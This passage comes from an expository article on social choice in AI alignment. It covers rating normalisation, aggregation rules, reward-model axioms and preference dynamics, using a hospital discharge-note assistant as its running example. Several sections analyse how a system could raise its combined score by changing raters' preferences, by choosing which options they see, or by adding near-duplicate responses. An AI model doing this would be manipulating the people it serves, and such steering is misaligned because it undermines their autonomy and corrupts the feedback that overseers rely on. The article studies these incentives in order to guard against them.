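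They also make a geometric argument. Someone whose ratings are flat, meaning the same for every option, has no effect on the choice, so a person's say can be measured by the distance from their ratings to the nearest flat ratings. The ratings of *n* options form a point in *n*-dimensional space. The nearest flat point gives every option the person's mean rating, and the straight-line distance to it is √*n* times the standard deviation. Equal say then means equal standard deviations, or equivalently equal variances. This result depends on the measure of distance. If distance is the largest difference on any one option, the same argument supports equal ranges, and so min-max scaling.

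A separate argument, based on voting power, considers how much decisions improve by a person's own standards when that person gets slightly more weight. Only equal variance makes this improvement the same for everyone. If one counts only how often the extra weight changes the decision, the argument favors a different measure of spread. Because the most natural version of both arguments supports equal variance, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively prefer it. A collaborator on the search, who also wrote *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, said that the search had in a certain sense failed.

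The essay *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* raises an objection that applies specifically to people. Suppose Bob wants exactly one outcome and finds all the others equally worthless. With *n* options, dividing by the standard deviation gives his favourite a score of √(*n* − 1), which is 1.41 for three options and 100 for 10,001. In the bigger case, the gap between Bob's favourite and any other option is about 100 units. For someone who likes half of the options and dislikes the other half, the gap between a liked and a disliked option is only 2 units, so Bob can outvote 50 such people. Min-max scaling would cap him at 1. The danger is small for a hospital with three styles but much larger for a system that chooses among a vast number of possible outputs, where a few people with very narrow tastes could dominate the total.

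### Ratings with gaps

Every group in the hospital rates every style, but on a large platform each person rates only a few items. Min-max scaling can then give the same item different scores even when everyone agrees. Suppose all nurses would rate styles A, B and C at 2, 6 and 8. After scaling, B gets a 1 from a nurse who has seen only A and B, but a 0 from a nurse who has seen only B and C. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) prove in *Robust Sparse Voting* that no reasonable method can reliably recover a shared preference from such partial ratings if it rescales each person's ratings without using anyone else's.

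Allouah and colleagues' own method, Mehestan, relies on the items that people have rated in common. In their example, all raters agree that four items are worth −2, −1, 1 and 2, but they use different scales. Half of them score only items 1 to 3, as −3, −2 and 0. The other half score only items 2 to 4, as 0, 4 and 6. Mehestan makes the two sets of scores comparable in four steps.

1. It applies min-max scaling to each person. The half that saw items 1 to 3 now has 0, ⅓ and 1, and the half that saw items 2 to 4 has 0, ⅔ and 1. They appear to disagree about items 2 and 3.
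2. It compares the gaps between items that people share and stretches each person's scale to match the average. Here both halves have a gap of ⅔ between items 2 and 3, so nothing changes.
3. It compares levels on the shared items and shifts each person by their average difference from all raters. One half moves down by ⅙ and the other up by ⅙.
4. It combines the scores for each item with a modified median. Everyone now agrees on −⅙, ⅙, ⅚ and 1⅙, and the gaps stand in the ratio 1 : 2 : 1, as they do in the true values.

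These steps use modified averages and medians that stop any one rater from moving an item's final score by more than a chosen limit *L*. An ordinary median gives no such protection on an item that only a malicious rater has scored. With this limit, each item needs more than (8/*L*) × (largest gap / smallest gap)² ratings to guarantee recovery of a shared preference, where the gaps are between the true values. With *L* = 0.1, the four items above would need more than 1,280 ratings each.

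Mehestan can perform well with far fewer. In simulations with 150 raters and 300 items, Allouah and colleagues removed the scores that half of the raters gave the best items and the scores that the other half gave the worst items. Mehestan recovered the true values once people had rated enough items, while the median of min-max scores did not. With very few ratings, min-max did better, because too few people had rated the same items for Mehestan to compare their scores.

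All the honest raters in these tests shared one underlying preference, as they do in the guarantee. Stakeholders who disagree are a harder case. Allouah and colleagues also suggest running the scaling steps only occasionally to save computing time, assuming that people's scaling factors vary little over time. That assumption can fail when a system changes how its raters see their options.

### What goes wrong when preferences move

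Suppose the hospital's patients halve all their ratings, from 9, 6 and 1 to 4.5, 3 and 0.5. Their min-max scores are still 1, 0.63 and 0. Their ranks and their scores after division by the standard deviation also stay the same. If patients halved their ratings because the assistant started leaving the ward's telephone number out of notes in every style, they are worse off, but the combined score does not fall. The formulas are designed to remove differences in *a* and *b*, and halving every rating changes only *a*.

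Suppose instead that the nurses stop hoping for C, perhaps because they have heard that the hospital will never adopt it, and rate it 6 instead of 8. Their score for B rises from 0.67 to 1, although B has not improved and they still rate it 6. Their score for C stays at 1, although its rating has fallen. B's total rises to 2.13 and overtakes C's 2.00. A hospital that already used B would record a gain in satisfaction that came entirely from disappointment about C. Whether lowered hopes should count is an ethical question, but a hospital that uses min-max scaling counts them even if it has never discussed that question.

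The endpoints also depend on which options people have seen, and the system may control that. Suppose the assistant shows the administrators a sample of a useless style D, and they rate it 0. Their scores for A, B and C become 0.6, 0.8 and 1, because D is now the bottom of their scale. The totals become 1.60, 2.09 and 2.00, so B beats C. No one's ratings of A, B and C have changed, so an auditor who looked for influence on preferences among them would find none.

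Ranks have a similar weakness. If the assistant also offers two slightly worse copies of B, and everyone ranks them just below B, the rank totals across the five options are 4 for A, 9 for B and 8 for C, so B wins again. Stanford explains that this method, the Borda count, lets the choice between two options depend on how many others each voter places between them. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, no normalisation that respects unanimity and avoids dictatorship is independent of irrelevant options or immune to lying. In the hospital, patients who wanted to stop C could raise B's total to 2.17 by rating B at 9 instead of 6.

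### Scale shift and the then-test

The patients who halved their ratings may be using lower numbers for the same opinions, which would be a scale shift. If so, the min-max scores correctly stayed the same, and a fall in the raw total would have wrongly suggested that the patients were less satisfied.

Health researchers study this problem as part of what they call *response shift*. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, trace the term to a 1979 study of training meant to reduce dogmatism. Participants rated themselves more dogmatic after the training but said in interviews that it had helped. The researchers suspected that participants had changed their standard for what counts as dogmatic.

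The most widely used definition of response shift, from Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz in 1999, is a change in the meaning of a person's self-evaluation, with three possible causes. In *recalibration*, the person's internal standard changes. Vanier and colleagues give the example of someone who rates chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, then suffers renal colic and afterwards rates the same back pain at 3, because the worst pain they can imagine is now worse. In *reprioritisation*, the person gives different weight to parts of what the scale measures, as when friendships come to matter more than mobility after a car crash. In *reconceptualisation*, the person redefines what is being rated. Only recalibration is a scale shift in the sense used here. A nurse who starts to care more about brevity than completeness has reprioritised, which is a change of preference.

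Response shift is common but usually modest. Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023), in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, reviewed 150 studies, of which 130 found response shift. However, only 793 of the 4,868 effects tested showed it. Most median effects for recalibration were between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations. Serious illness changes people's lives more than a new style of paperwork does, so these figures are at best a rough guide to response shift in people who rate an AI system.

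The ratings can rule out a pure scale shift. If a person only stretches, squeezes or slides the scale, the new ratings equal *a* × old + *b* with *a* positive, and the min-max scores do not change. The period of style A reversed the order of the nurses' ratings, so their preferences must have changed, whether or not their scale also shifted. The patients' halved ratings fit the formula exactly, so we cannot tell from the ratings alone whether the patients lost anything.

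To separate the two explanations, researchers can use the *then-test*. At the follow-up, people rate their present state and then rate their original state again by their current standards. The observed change splits into two parts:

later − earlier = (later − then) + (then − earlier).

On the usual reading, "later − then" is real change and "then − earlier" is recalibration. Suppose the patients' rating of style A has fallen from 9 to 4.5, and the hospital asks them to rate their first notes again. An answer of 4.5 would mean the whole fall was recalibration, 9 would mean it was all real loss, and 6 would mean 3 points were recalibration and 1.5 were real loss.

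This only works if people remember their original state accurately. Vanier and colleagues describe a rival explanation, in which people infer their past state from how they feel now and how much they think they should have changed, instead of recalling it. For example, someone who expects a course to have improved a skill may remember being worse at it than they were. *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, a study of knee-ligament surgery, acknowledges that no valid method can separate recall error from recalibration. Its researchers counted only differences of at least a tenth of the scale.

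People also do not all err in the same direction. *Response shifting*, a synthesis of qualitative research, describes a study of 65 patients. Eleven said they had described their initial symptoms more favourably in some then-test answers than in their first answers, and six said they had described them less favourably in some. Three patients were in both groups. An operator therefore cannot correct the test by subtracting a standard amount of bias.

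The hospital has an advantage over a pain clinic because it can show patients the original notes again instead of relying on their memory of the text. But patients would no longer be newly discharged and anxious when they reread them. Another method is to ask people where the ends of their old scale would fall on their new one. If the worst pain they could once imagine would now rate 6, and no pain is still 0, an old 5 converts to 5 × 6/10 = 3. This accounts for the back-pain example. Sawatzky and colleagues describe studies that use this conversion.

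### Fixing the scale or recomputing it

An operator who collects ratings repeatedly must choose whether to keep the original endpoints or find new ones each time. After the hospital's period of style A, this choice considerably affects the totals.

| After the period of style A | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ratings | 26 | 16 | 8 |
| Min-max, recomputed | 3.00 | 1.23 | 0.00 |
| Min-max, endpoints fixed at the start | 4.67 | 1.79 | 0.33 |

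With recomputed endpoints, B's total falls from 1.79 to 1.23, although every group rates B the same as before. It falls because A raises the maximum for nurses and administrators. Recomputing also makes the scores depend on which options are available. When only two options remain, min-max scaling gives each person's preferred option a 1 and the other a 0, so adding the scores amounts to a majority vote. With Arrow's three voters, that brings back the cycle of majorities. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that every method in this family that rescales separately for each decision can produce such cycles. They prefer a scale that does not change as the decision-maker learns about the options, partly because someone whose scale changes may make a choice knowing they will later regret it.

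Fixed endpoints avoid all three failures described above. If the patients halve their ratings, B's total falls from 1.79 to 1.42, reflecting the possible loss. If the nurses lower C to 6, C's score falls and B's doesn't change. Showing the administrators style D doesn't affect the other styles' scores.

But a fixed scale cannot correct for a scale shift, so if the patients had only become stricter raters, the fall to 1.42 would be an error. A fixed scale also gives extra weight to rating changes by people who started with a narrow range. The administrators' rating of A rose by 5 points and the nurses' by 7, but on the fixed scale the administrators' rise adds 2.5 to A's total and the nurses' only 1.17, because the administrators originally used a range of 2. An operator could therefore raise the total most by changing the minds of the people who had seemed to care least. Someone who joins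 the hospital later also has no original scale to use.

Asking about a wider set of possibilities at the outset can make a fixed scale less dependent on the options currently available. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare hypothetical results of a transplant system, such as different balances between deaths on the waiting list and survival after surgery, whether or not any current policy could achieve them. They scaled each person's weights on these goals to add up to 1. The scale then stays the same when the available policies change, although the weights would need revising if people came to value the goals differently.

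As a compromise, the hospital can keep its two reference notes unchanged and ask people to rate them again each round. If the patients halve their rating of the senior clinician's note along with everything else, from 10 to 5, style A still scores 4.5/5 = 0.9, and the operator can treat the change as a scale shift. If they still give the clinician's note 10, style A's score drops to 0.45 and the operator can see the loss. The method fails if the system has changed what people think of the reference notes. Patients who have grown used to the assistant's short sentences may now find the clinician's note long-winded and therefore rate it 5. Style A would then still score 0.9, even if it had become worse.

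## What each aggregation rule rewards when preferences can be moved

Satisfaction scores on a common scale must still be combined to reach one decision. The aggregation rule determines whose dissatisfaction counts, and therefore whose change of mind would raise the combined score most.

### Six rules and the case for each

The sum, minimum, product and median combine the stakeholders' scores for an option, while Borda and Copeland use only rankings. The last column shows what the hospital would choose at the start, using min-max scores for the rules that need scores.

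| Rule | An option's combined score | Main justification | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | All scores added | Everyone's satisfaction counts equally | C |
| Minimum | The lowest score | Protects the worst-off | B |
| Product (Nash) | All scores multiplied | Favours broad approval over lopsided approval | B |
| Median | The middle score | One extreme rater cannot drag the result | C |
| Borda | Options ranked below it, added over stakeholders | Favours what most people find acceptable | C |
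| Copeland | Rivals that it beats by majority | Follows the majority in every head-to-head contest | C |

The usual argument for the sum is Harsanyi's theorem. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses it to justify looking only at weighted sums. The theorem assumes that the group's preferences obey the standard axioms for choice under risk and that the group is indifferent whenever all its members are. But it doesn't rule out small gains for many people outweighing a disaster for a few.

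The product and the minimum both address that worry. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The sums are equal, but for one person from each half, the products are 4 and 3 and the minimums are 2 and 1, so both rules rank the even response higher. The product also needs no common unit, because doubling one group's scores doubles the product for every option and doesn't change their ranking. It does need a meaningful zero, because a single score of zero makes the whole product zero, however satisfied everyone else is. This is why style A starts with a product of 0 even though the patients give it the top score.

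Under the median, nearly half of a group can hate the winner without affecting the result, as the patients do with style C. Borda favours options that many people find acceptable over options that fewer people strongly support, and Halpern and colleagues report the classic criticism that this gives bland options an advantage. Copeland's rule picks the *Condorcet winner*, the option that beats every rival head-to-head, if one exists. Style C is the Condorcet winner here because nurses and administrators both prefer it to A and to B.

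### The rule inside a reward model

As described earlier, an idealised reward model ranks responses as the Borda count would. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for pairs that developers draw uniformly at random. Halpern and colleagues' survey gives a short proof. At the best fit, each response's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, must equal its actual win rate, since otherwise raising or lowering its reward would improve the fit. The predicted win rate rises with the reward, so a response that wins more often must have a higher reward.

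A win rate measures how many people prefer a response but not how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Suppose four in five users lose 1 point of utility when the chatbot mentions the grants and the fifth gains 10. Mentioning them raises average utility by 1.2 points but loses 80 per cent of comparisons, so the reward model learns to give higher scores to responses that leave them out. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that giving less weight to extreme utilities can also be a safeguard, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

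No algorithm can solve this problem with the same data, because Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons do not always contain enough information to rank responses by average utility. Ranking by the minimum or the product is even harder. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show that, under weak conditions, only averages and other weighted sums give the same ranking for every set of utilities that fits the comparisons. For example, adding 5 to all of one group's utilities would change none of its comparisons but could change which group is worst off. Knowing more about each annotator helps. Halpern and colleagues describe models in which two comparisons per person, instead of one, reveal the mix of preferences in the population well enough to apply any of these rules.

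Developers can also change the rule without meaning to. Many reduce several annotators' answers on a pair to a single majority label before they fit the reward. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the rule from Borda to Copeland.

The winner can also depend on how often each response is included in comparisons. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user and three responses. Raising the third response's share of the comparison pool from 2 to 4 per cent changes which of the other two ranks higher, even with unlimited data. They found the same sensitivity in survey answers from 5,101 Americans about buying an electric car. With evenly sampled comparisons, the Borda winner was an answer that none of the three political groups ranked first, and a moderate change in the sampling produced a different winner.

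In an election, the candidates don't change while people vote. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of the field, repeats Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig's observation that in RLHF the model changes as developers collect the data. A system that writes the responses being compared can therefore change its own Borda score without changing anyone's preferences.

### What a fitted reward can get wrong

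Borda respects unanimity, because a response that everyone prefers to another also has the higher win rate. A reward model used in practice may not respect unanimity, because it has to score responses nobody has rated and so computes rewards from features of the text.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests the simplest such model, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features, against two axioms. *Pareto optimality* requires that if every rater prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher reward. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires the rewards to reproduce any ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, provided the model can express it. The paper proves that fitting the model with the Bradley–Terry loss, or with any of a broad family of similar losses, can violate both axioms even when every rater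 supplies a complete ranking.

Their counterexample has responses *a*, *b* and *c*, with two features each: (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). A majority of raters ranks them *a*, *b*, *c* and the rest rank them *c*, *b*, *a*. The best fit spaces the three rewards evenly, which takes a positive weight on the first feature and no weight on the second. Ge and colleagues then place a near-copy beside each response. The copy of *c* has slightly less of the first feature and a tiny bit more of the second. Everyone prefers this copy to *c*, the majority because they care a great deal about the second feature and the minority because they dislike the first. But the fitted reward depends almost entirely on the first feature, so it scores the copy below *c*. The disputes about *a*, *b* and *c* dominate the fit, and the one comparison on which everybody agrees barely affects it. (The published proof contains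 an incorrect value, which Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, say can be corrected without losing the result.)

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that unanimity can still fail with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer. They also show that a weighted-sum reward respects unanimity, under suitable assumptions, if the comparisons point evenly in all directions of the feature space and are equally long, although it can still contradict a consistent majority. Operators would have to work to get such data, because a language model's responses to a prompt tend to cluster around a few kinds of answer.

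Another remedy is to change the rule. Ge and colleagues first tried penalising the reward only where it contradicts a majority. This secures majority consistency, but they prove that no weighted-sum reward based on majorities alone can always respect unanimity. They then designed a version of Copeland's rule that fills the ranking from the top, choosing for each place the response with the most majority wins among those that a weighted-sum reward could put there without overriding a unanimous preference. This rule satisfies both majority consistency and unanimity. They stress that their results are theoretical and that they did not set out to outperform existing RLHF methods.

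Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often the violations occur in rankings from the Habermas Machine experiment, in which people in groups of five each ranked four machine-written statements. A weighted-sum reward fitted with the Bradley–Terry model reversed 17.5 per cent of majority and unanimous preferences combined, and 2.2 per cent of the unanimous ones. Their own method, which penalises the reward for each reversal, reduced these figures to 1.4 per cent and 0.4 per cent. Both rewards were tested on the comparisons used to fit them, so the results do not show how either would rank new statements.

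Both axioms take the raters' preferences as given. After the hospital's period of using style A, all three groups rank A first, B second and C third, so a reward model that satisfies the axioms must also rank A first. Such a model matches its raters' preferences more closely than one that doesn't satisfy them, whether or not the system has changed those preferences.

### Whom it pays to influence

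The incentive to change people's preferences arises when a person or a training process selects policies by the combined score each will earn after people have lived with it. The rules alone don't change anyone's preferences. The table shows how much style A's combined score would rise if the hospital persuaded one group to rate it one point higher, starting from raw ratings of 9, 2 and 3.

| Rule | Score of A | Extra point from patients | From nurses | From administrators |
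|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 14 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Product | 54 | +6 | +27 | +18 |
| Minimum | 2 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Median | 3 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

Under the sum, a point counts the same from anyone, so the best target is whoever gains the most points per unit of effort. Under the product, a point counts for more when it comes from a group with a low score. A point from the nurses, who are at 2, raises the product four and a half times as much as one from the patients, who are at 9. The minimum depends only on the nurses until they reach the administrators' score of 3, after which both groups have to rise for it to increase. The median depends only on the administrators, because their score is in the middle.

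With Borda or Copeland, a higher rating for A matters only if it moves A above another style in a group's ranking. The administrators are the closest to making that change. Once they rate A just above 4, it passes B in their ranking, which adds a point to A's Borda score and gives A a majority over B. The nurses would have to raise their rating of A by more than 4 points to have the same effect.

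Protective rules such as the minimum help keep the people with the strongest complaint from being neglected, but they also make those people's preferences the most valuable ones to change. The hospital can raise the lowest score by writing notes that the nurses like better or by getting the nurses to like the notes it already writes, and either change counts equally under the minimum.

In ordinary reward modelling, the people most worth influencing are those with weak preferences. In the Bradley–Terry model, someone who values one response *d* points above another picks it with probability σ(*d*), and a small push changes that probability in proportion to σ(*d*) × (1 − σ(*d*)). This is 0.25 for a person who is indifferent and about 0.018 for a person with a 4-point preference, so the same push changes the indifferent person's probability about fourteen times as much. Shirali and colleagues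 describe a case where raters with weak preferences decide the result. One third of users strongly want long summaries, one third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Average utility favours long and short equally, but Borda picks medium. In the experiments that Kanwal and Tran review, weak preferences were also the easiest to change, so a method that gives a weak preference a full vote puts the most weight on the preferences that are easiest to change.

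*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), by Kim, Zhang and colleagues, describes a case in which one group prefers the first of two responses, another prefers the second, and the groups are almost equal in size. RLHF without its penalty for moving away from the original model always gives the response with slightly more support. If a very small share of the population changes sides, it always gives the other response instead. Near a tie, an operator could therefore secure a favoured outcome by influencing very few people.

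### Style A over several periods

The same rules can score a whole plan if the hospital adds up each period's result. Consider plans that use one style throughout. Under the plan for A, the stakeholders judge the first period by their original preferences and every later period by their changed ones. The plans for B and C earn the same score in every period. If A scores *a*₁ at first and *a*₂ afterwards, and its best rival scores *b* each time, then A is ahead after *T* periods when

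*a*₁ + (*T* − 1) × *a*₂ > *T* × *b*.

For this table the hospital recomputes the min-max scores each period.

| Rule | A, first period | A, later periods | Best rival, every period | A is the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of raw ratings | 14 | 26 | 16 (B) | from two periods |
| Product of min-max scores | 0 | 1 | 0.21 (B) | from two periods |
| Sum of min-max scores | 1 | 3 | 2 (C) | from three, tied at two |
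| Minimum of min-max scores | 0 | 1 | 0.5 (B) | from three, tied at two |
| Borda | 2 | 6 | 4 (C) | from three, tied at two |
| Median of min-max scores | 0 | 1 | 1 (C) | never |
| Copeland | 0 | 2 | 2 (C) | never |

No rule picks style A for a single period. Over a longer horizon, five of the seven pick it because the gains from raters coming to like A outweigh one bad period. A never wins under the median of min-max scores because C already scores 1, the maximum, and A can only match that after losing the first period. A never wins under Copeland either, since C already beats both of its rivals. If an option can earn the highest possible score in every period without changing anyone's preferences, changing them can't produce a better result.

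These thresholds are specific to this example and do not rank the rules in general. They depend on the normalisation as well as the rule. If the median is applied to raw ratings, A scores 3 in the first period and 9 after that, while B scores 6 throughout, so A ties with B over two periods and wins over three or more. If the min-max endpoints are fixed at the start, the sum favours A from two periods instead of three.

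The results also depend on who changes. Suppose the nurses come round to A as before but the administrators keep their original ratings. The raw sum still favours A from two periods, since 14 + 21 = 35 beats 32, but A never wins under any other rule in the table. A's product and minimum stay at 0 as long as one group keeps A at the bottom of its scale. These two rules therefore reward a plan that can win over all of the dissatisfied but discourage one that can win over only some.

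### Why resistance to lying does not help

A rule that resists misreporting can still reward an AI for changing what people want. In the example, the median of raw ratings, which is strategy-proof, favours style A from three periods onward, while Copeland's rule, which is open to insincere voting, never does.

A method can have one property without the other because strategy-proofness takes people's true preferences as fixed. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that every strategy-proof method works by offering each person a menu that depends only on other people's reports and choosing that person's favourite from it. A nurse cannot add to her menu by lying. But if a month of style A changes her favourite, the method chooses the new one, and strategy-proofness doesn't require comparing it with what she wanted before.

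### Proportional rules

Rules that split the outputs among groups reduce the value of shifting a few people's preferences near a tie. Kim and colleagues propose that a policy should serve each group's favourite response with a probability of at least some guaranteed fraction of the group's population share. The purest version is *random dictatorship*, which picks a person at random and gives that person's favourite response. With groups of 51 and 49 per cent, it serves the larger group's favourite 51 per cent of the time. Moving 2 per cent of people to the other side changes 2 per cent of the outputs, whereas under majority rule it would change all of them.

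Kim and colleagues also cap how often a group can get its favourite response by misreporting, based on the group's size. They note that this differs from strategy-proofness because it limits how over-represented a group can become, not whether an individual gains by lying. The cap also assumes that the group's true size is fixed. An operator who converts people to the group makes it larger, which raises the cap.

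Unless preferences are close to tied, proportional rules create an incentive to convert people that majority rule lacks. With a 70 to 30 split, majority rule already gives the larger group everything, so one more convert does not change the policy. Under random dictatorship, every convert adds to the favoured response's share, however lopsided the split. An operator scored on the share of people who get their favourite has a further reason to make preferences alike. If a proportion *w* favours one response and the rest favour the other, the score under this rule is *w*² + (1 − *w*)², which is 0.50 for an even split, 0.58 for 70 to 30 and 1 when everyone agrees.

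Random dictatorship also needs information that standard RLHF data lacks. Two populations can produce identical pairwise comparisons even if different numbers of people rank each response first. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which group sizes are compatible with the comparisons and build a policy from that range.

Other randomised rules stay closer to the majority. A *maximal lottery* assigns probabilities to the options so that no other option or lottery beats it on average in a head-to-head vote. It puts all its weight on a Condorcet winner if there is one, so it would choose C for the hospital before the period of style A, and A afterwards. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes a way to approximate such a lottery while voters arrive, leave and change their minds. A randomly chosen voter draws two labelled balls from an urn, relabels the one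 she likes less to match the other, and puts both back. With enough balls, the frequencies with which options win over time come close to the probabilities in a maximal lottery. The process needs no new election when people's views change, but it cannot distinguish changes the system caused from other changes.

### Protected minorities

An operator can also maximise total satisfaction while forbidding policies that leave any person or group too badly off. Wojtowicz and colleagues derive a family of such limits on harm, with the maximin rule, which maximises the lowest individual welfare, as a special case. Suppose the hospital rules out any style that a group rates below 3. The patients rate style C below 3 and the nurses rate style A below 3, so the hospital uses B. The limit stops the hospital from sacrificing the nurses to please the patients. But if the hospital checks the limit against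 current ratings, one more point from the nurses makes A permissible, which gives the hospital a reason to change their opinion.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a softer protection. Their method predicts a range of scores for each response, rather than a single score, and rates the response by the low end of the range. They trained both this method and an ordinary reward model on judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, the ordinary model scored the harmful answer higher 25 per cent of the time. Using the low end of the range reduced this to 13 per cent, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only slightly, from 68 to 66 per cent. The method protects minority concerns even when nobody has recorded who holds them. If its operators retrained it on later ratings, though, winning over the objectors would raise the scores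 much as it would under the minimum.

### A separate model for each group

The most direct way to avoid a conflict between groups is to give them different outputs. If the hospital's assistant wrote two versions of each discharge note, patients could read style A while nurses and administrators read style C. All three groups would get their favourite from the first period, and the sum of min-max scores would be 3, its maximum, so using A for everyone could never score higher.

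With raw ratings, the incentive to change preferences returns, but only later. Offering two versions earns 9 + 8 + 5 = 22 points per period. Using style A for everyone earns 14 points in the first period and 26 in each period after that, so its total ties at three periods and is higher from four. A hospital may therefore gain by changing people's preferences even when it can already satisfy the ones they have.

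Separate models also create a private channel to each group. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, cite earlier work showing that a single provider who can send each person a different message can exploit each one. In their own model, several providers with their own agendas compete, and each user picks the most useful AI system. If the providers' interests are varied enough to cover each user's interests in combination, personalised systems serve every user almost as well as a perfectly aligned provider would. If each provider must offer all users the same system, the market can settle on systems that tell nobody anything useful.

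In this model, providers can affect what users believe and do, but each user's goals are fixed. The result therefore gives some reassurance about misleading information but none about a provider that changes what its users want. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warm and attentive versions of a model left people keener on AI companionship, which suggests how a personal assistant might change its users' goals. The result also depends on users choosing well, and a user attached to one provider's assistant may misjudge which assistant is most useful.

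Some decisions cannot be split. Shirali and colleagues point out that an operator needs a single policy when it cannot tell which type of user it is serving, and may prefer one when a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. The hospital can produce two versions of a note, but it needs one medication list because patients, nurses and administrators all rely on it.

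## Choosing repeatedly for a group whose preferences respond

A hospital can choose its style of discharge note again each period, based on what patients, nurses and administrators now want and how the choice will change what they want later. Standard social choice theory does not model this, because it assumes that preferences are fixed. According to *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024), it also commonly assumes fixed voters, a fixed and finite set of options, and full information from every voter about every option. Parkes and Procaccia, in *Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences*, keep the voters and options fixed but let the preferences respond to each decision.

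### A voting rule as a policy

The states of their Markov decision process are preference profiles, here lists of everyone's rankings, and each action is the choice of one option for the coming period. After the choice, each person moves to a new ranking with a known transition probability that depends only on their present ranking and on the option chosen. People move independently of one another, so the probability of reaching a particular new profile is a product:

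Pr(new profile | profile, choice) = Pr₁(new ranking | ranking, choice) × … × Prₙ(new ranking | ranking, choice).

Suppose each group in the hospital counts as one person. In the starting profile, the patients rank the options ABC, while the nurses and administrators both rank them CBA. Choosing A is certain to lead to a profile in which all three rank them ABC, while choosing B or C leaves the profile unchanged.

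Because a policy, like a voting rule, names an option for every profile, Parkes and Procaccia can judge policies by the axioms that theorists developed for elections. The reward has no counterpart in an ordinary election. It is a number for each combination of profile and choice, and the best policy maximises

reward now + *γ* × expected value of the next profile,

where the discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, says how much a reward next period is worth compared with the same reward now. With *γ* = 0.9, a reward of 5 in every period is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 in total.

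The reward need not reflect what the stakeholders want. In one of Parkes and Procaccia's examples, the reward is 1 whenever the designer's own favourite wins and 0 otherwise. In another, the reward is 1 whenever the choice is a Condorcet winner, which gives the designer a reason to bring about a preference profile that has one.

### Counting people by type

With *m* options there are *m*! possible rankings, so *n* people can produce (*m*!)ⁿ profiles. The three groups ranking three styles can produce 6³ = 216 profiles. Twenty individual raters could produce 6²⁰, or about 3.7 quadrillion, which is too many to work through one at a time.

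Parkes and Procaccia reduce the number of cases by sorting people into types. Two people belong to the same type if they respond to every choice with the same probabilities. If the reward also does not depend on who holds which ranking, it is enough to track how many people of each type hold each ranking. If the twenty raters are all of one type, 53,130 possible sets of counts replace the 3.7 quadrillion profiles. With two types of ten people each, there are about 9 million. In general, *n* people of *k* types ranking *m* options produce at most (*n* + 1)^(*k* × *m*!) sets of counts, so for a fixed number of options and types, the work grows only polynomially with the number of people.

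Their running example is MoveOn, an American advocacy group that at the time had more than five million members and a handful of staff. The staff would classify members by features such as "moderate" or "progressive" and attach a transition model to each class. This works because such a group chooses among a few broad causes. With five options instead of three, even twenty raters of a single type produce more than 10²³ possible counts, and a language model chooses among far more than five responses.

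### Axioms for a policy

Parkes and Procaccia call an axiom local if it restricts the choice in each profile regardless of what the policy does in other profiles. Pareto optimality, for example, forbids the policy from choosing *y* in any profile where everyone prefers *x* to *y*. Unanimity and Condorcet consistency are also local. Unanimity requires the policy to choose an option that everyone ranks first, and Condorcet consistency requires it to choose the Condorcet winner when there is one. An algorithm can find the best policy that satisfies one or more of these axioms by deleting the forbidden choices from each profile before it optimises.

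The choice of axiom can determine which style the hospital ends up using. Suppose the director gets a reward of 1 for every period in which the assistant uses style A. Pareto optimality allows A at the start because the patients like it best, and unanimity doesn't apply, so the director can choose A immediately and make it everybody's favourite. Under Condorcet consistency, the director must begin with C, which nurses and administrators both rank first. Because a period of C changes nobody's ranking, the hospital then stays with C permanently. If C instead nudged the nurses towards A, Condorcet consistency would only delay the switch to A.

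Axioms that connect the choices in different profiles are harder to handle. Parkes and Procaccia give algorithms for two of them. One requires every option to win in at least one profile, and the other forbids a dictator, someone whose favourite wins in every profile. The best policy under either constraint can depend on the profile the group starts in. Parkes and Procaccia leave open how to handle other axioms efficiently, including monotonicity, which is roughly the requirement that an option should not lose because people came to like it more.

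Parkes and Procaccia also point out a loophole in the ban on dictators. The ban covers all profiles, including those that the group will never reach. A hospital that starts with A and keeps it gives the patients their favourite in every period, yet its policy still counts as non-dictatorial if it would have overruled them in some profile that never arises. A ban that applied only to reachable profiles would be more useful for an operator whose choices determine which profiles arise, but they describe computing the best policy under such a ban as an open problem.

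### Steering a group to unanimity

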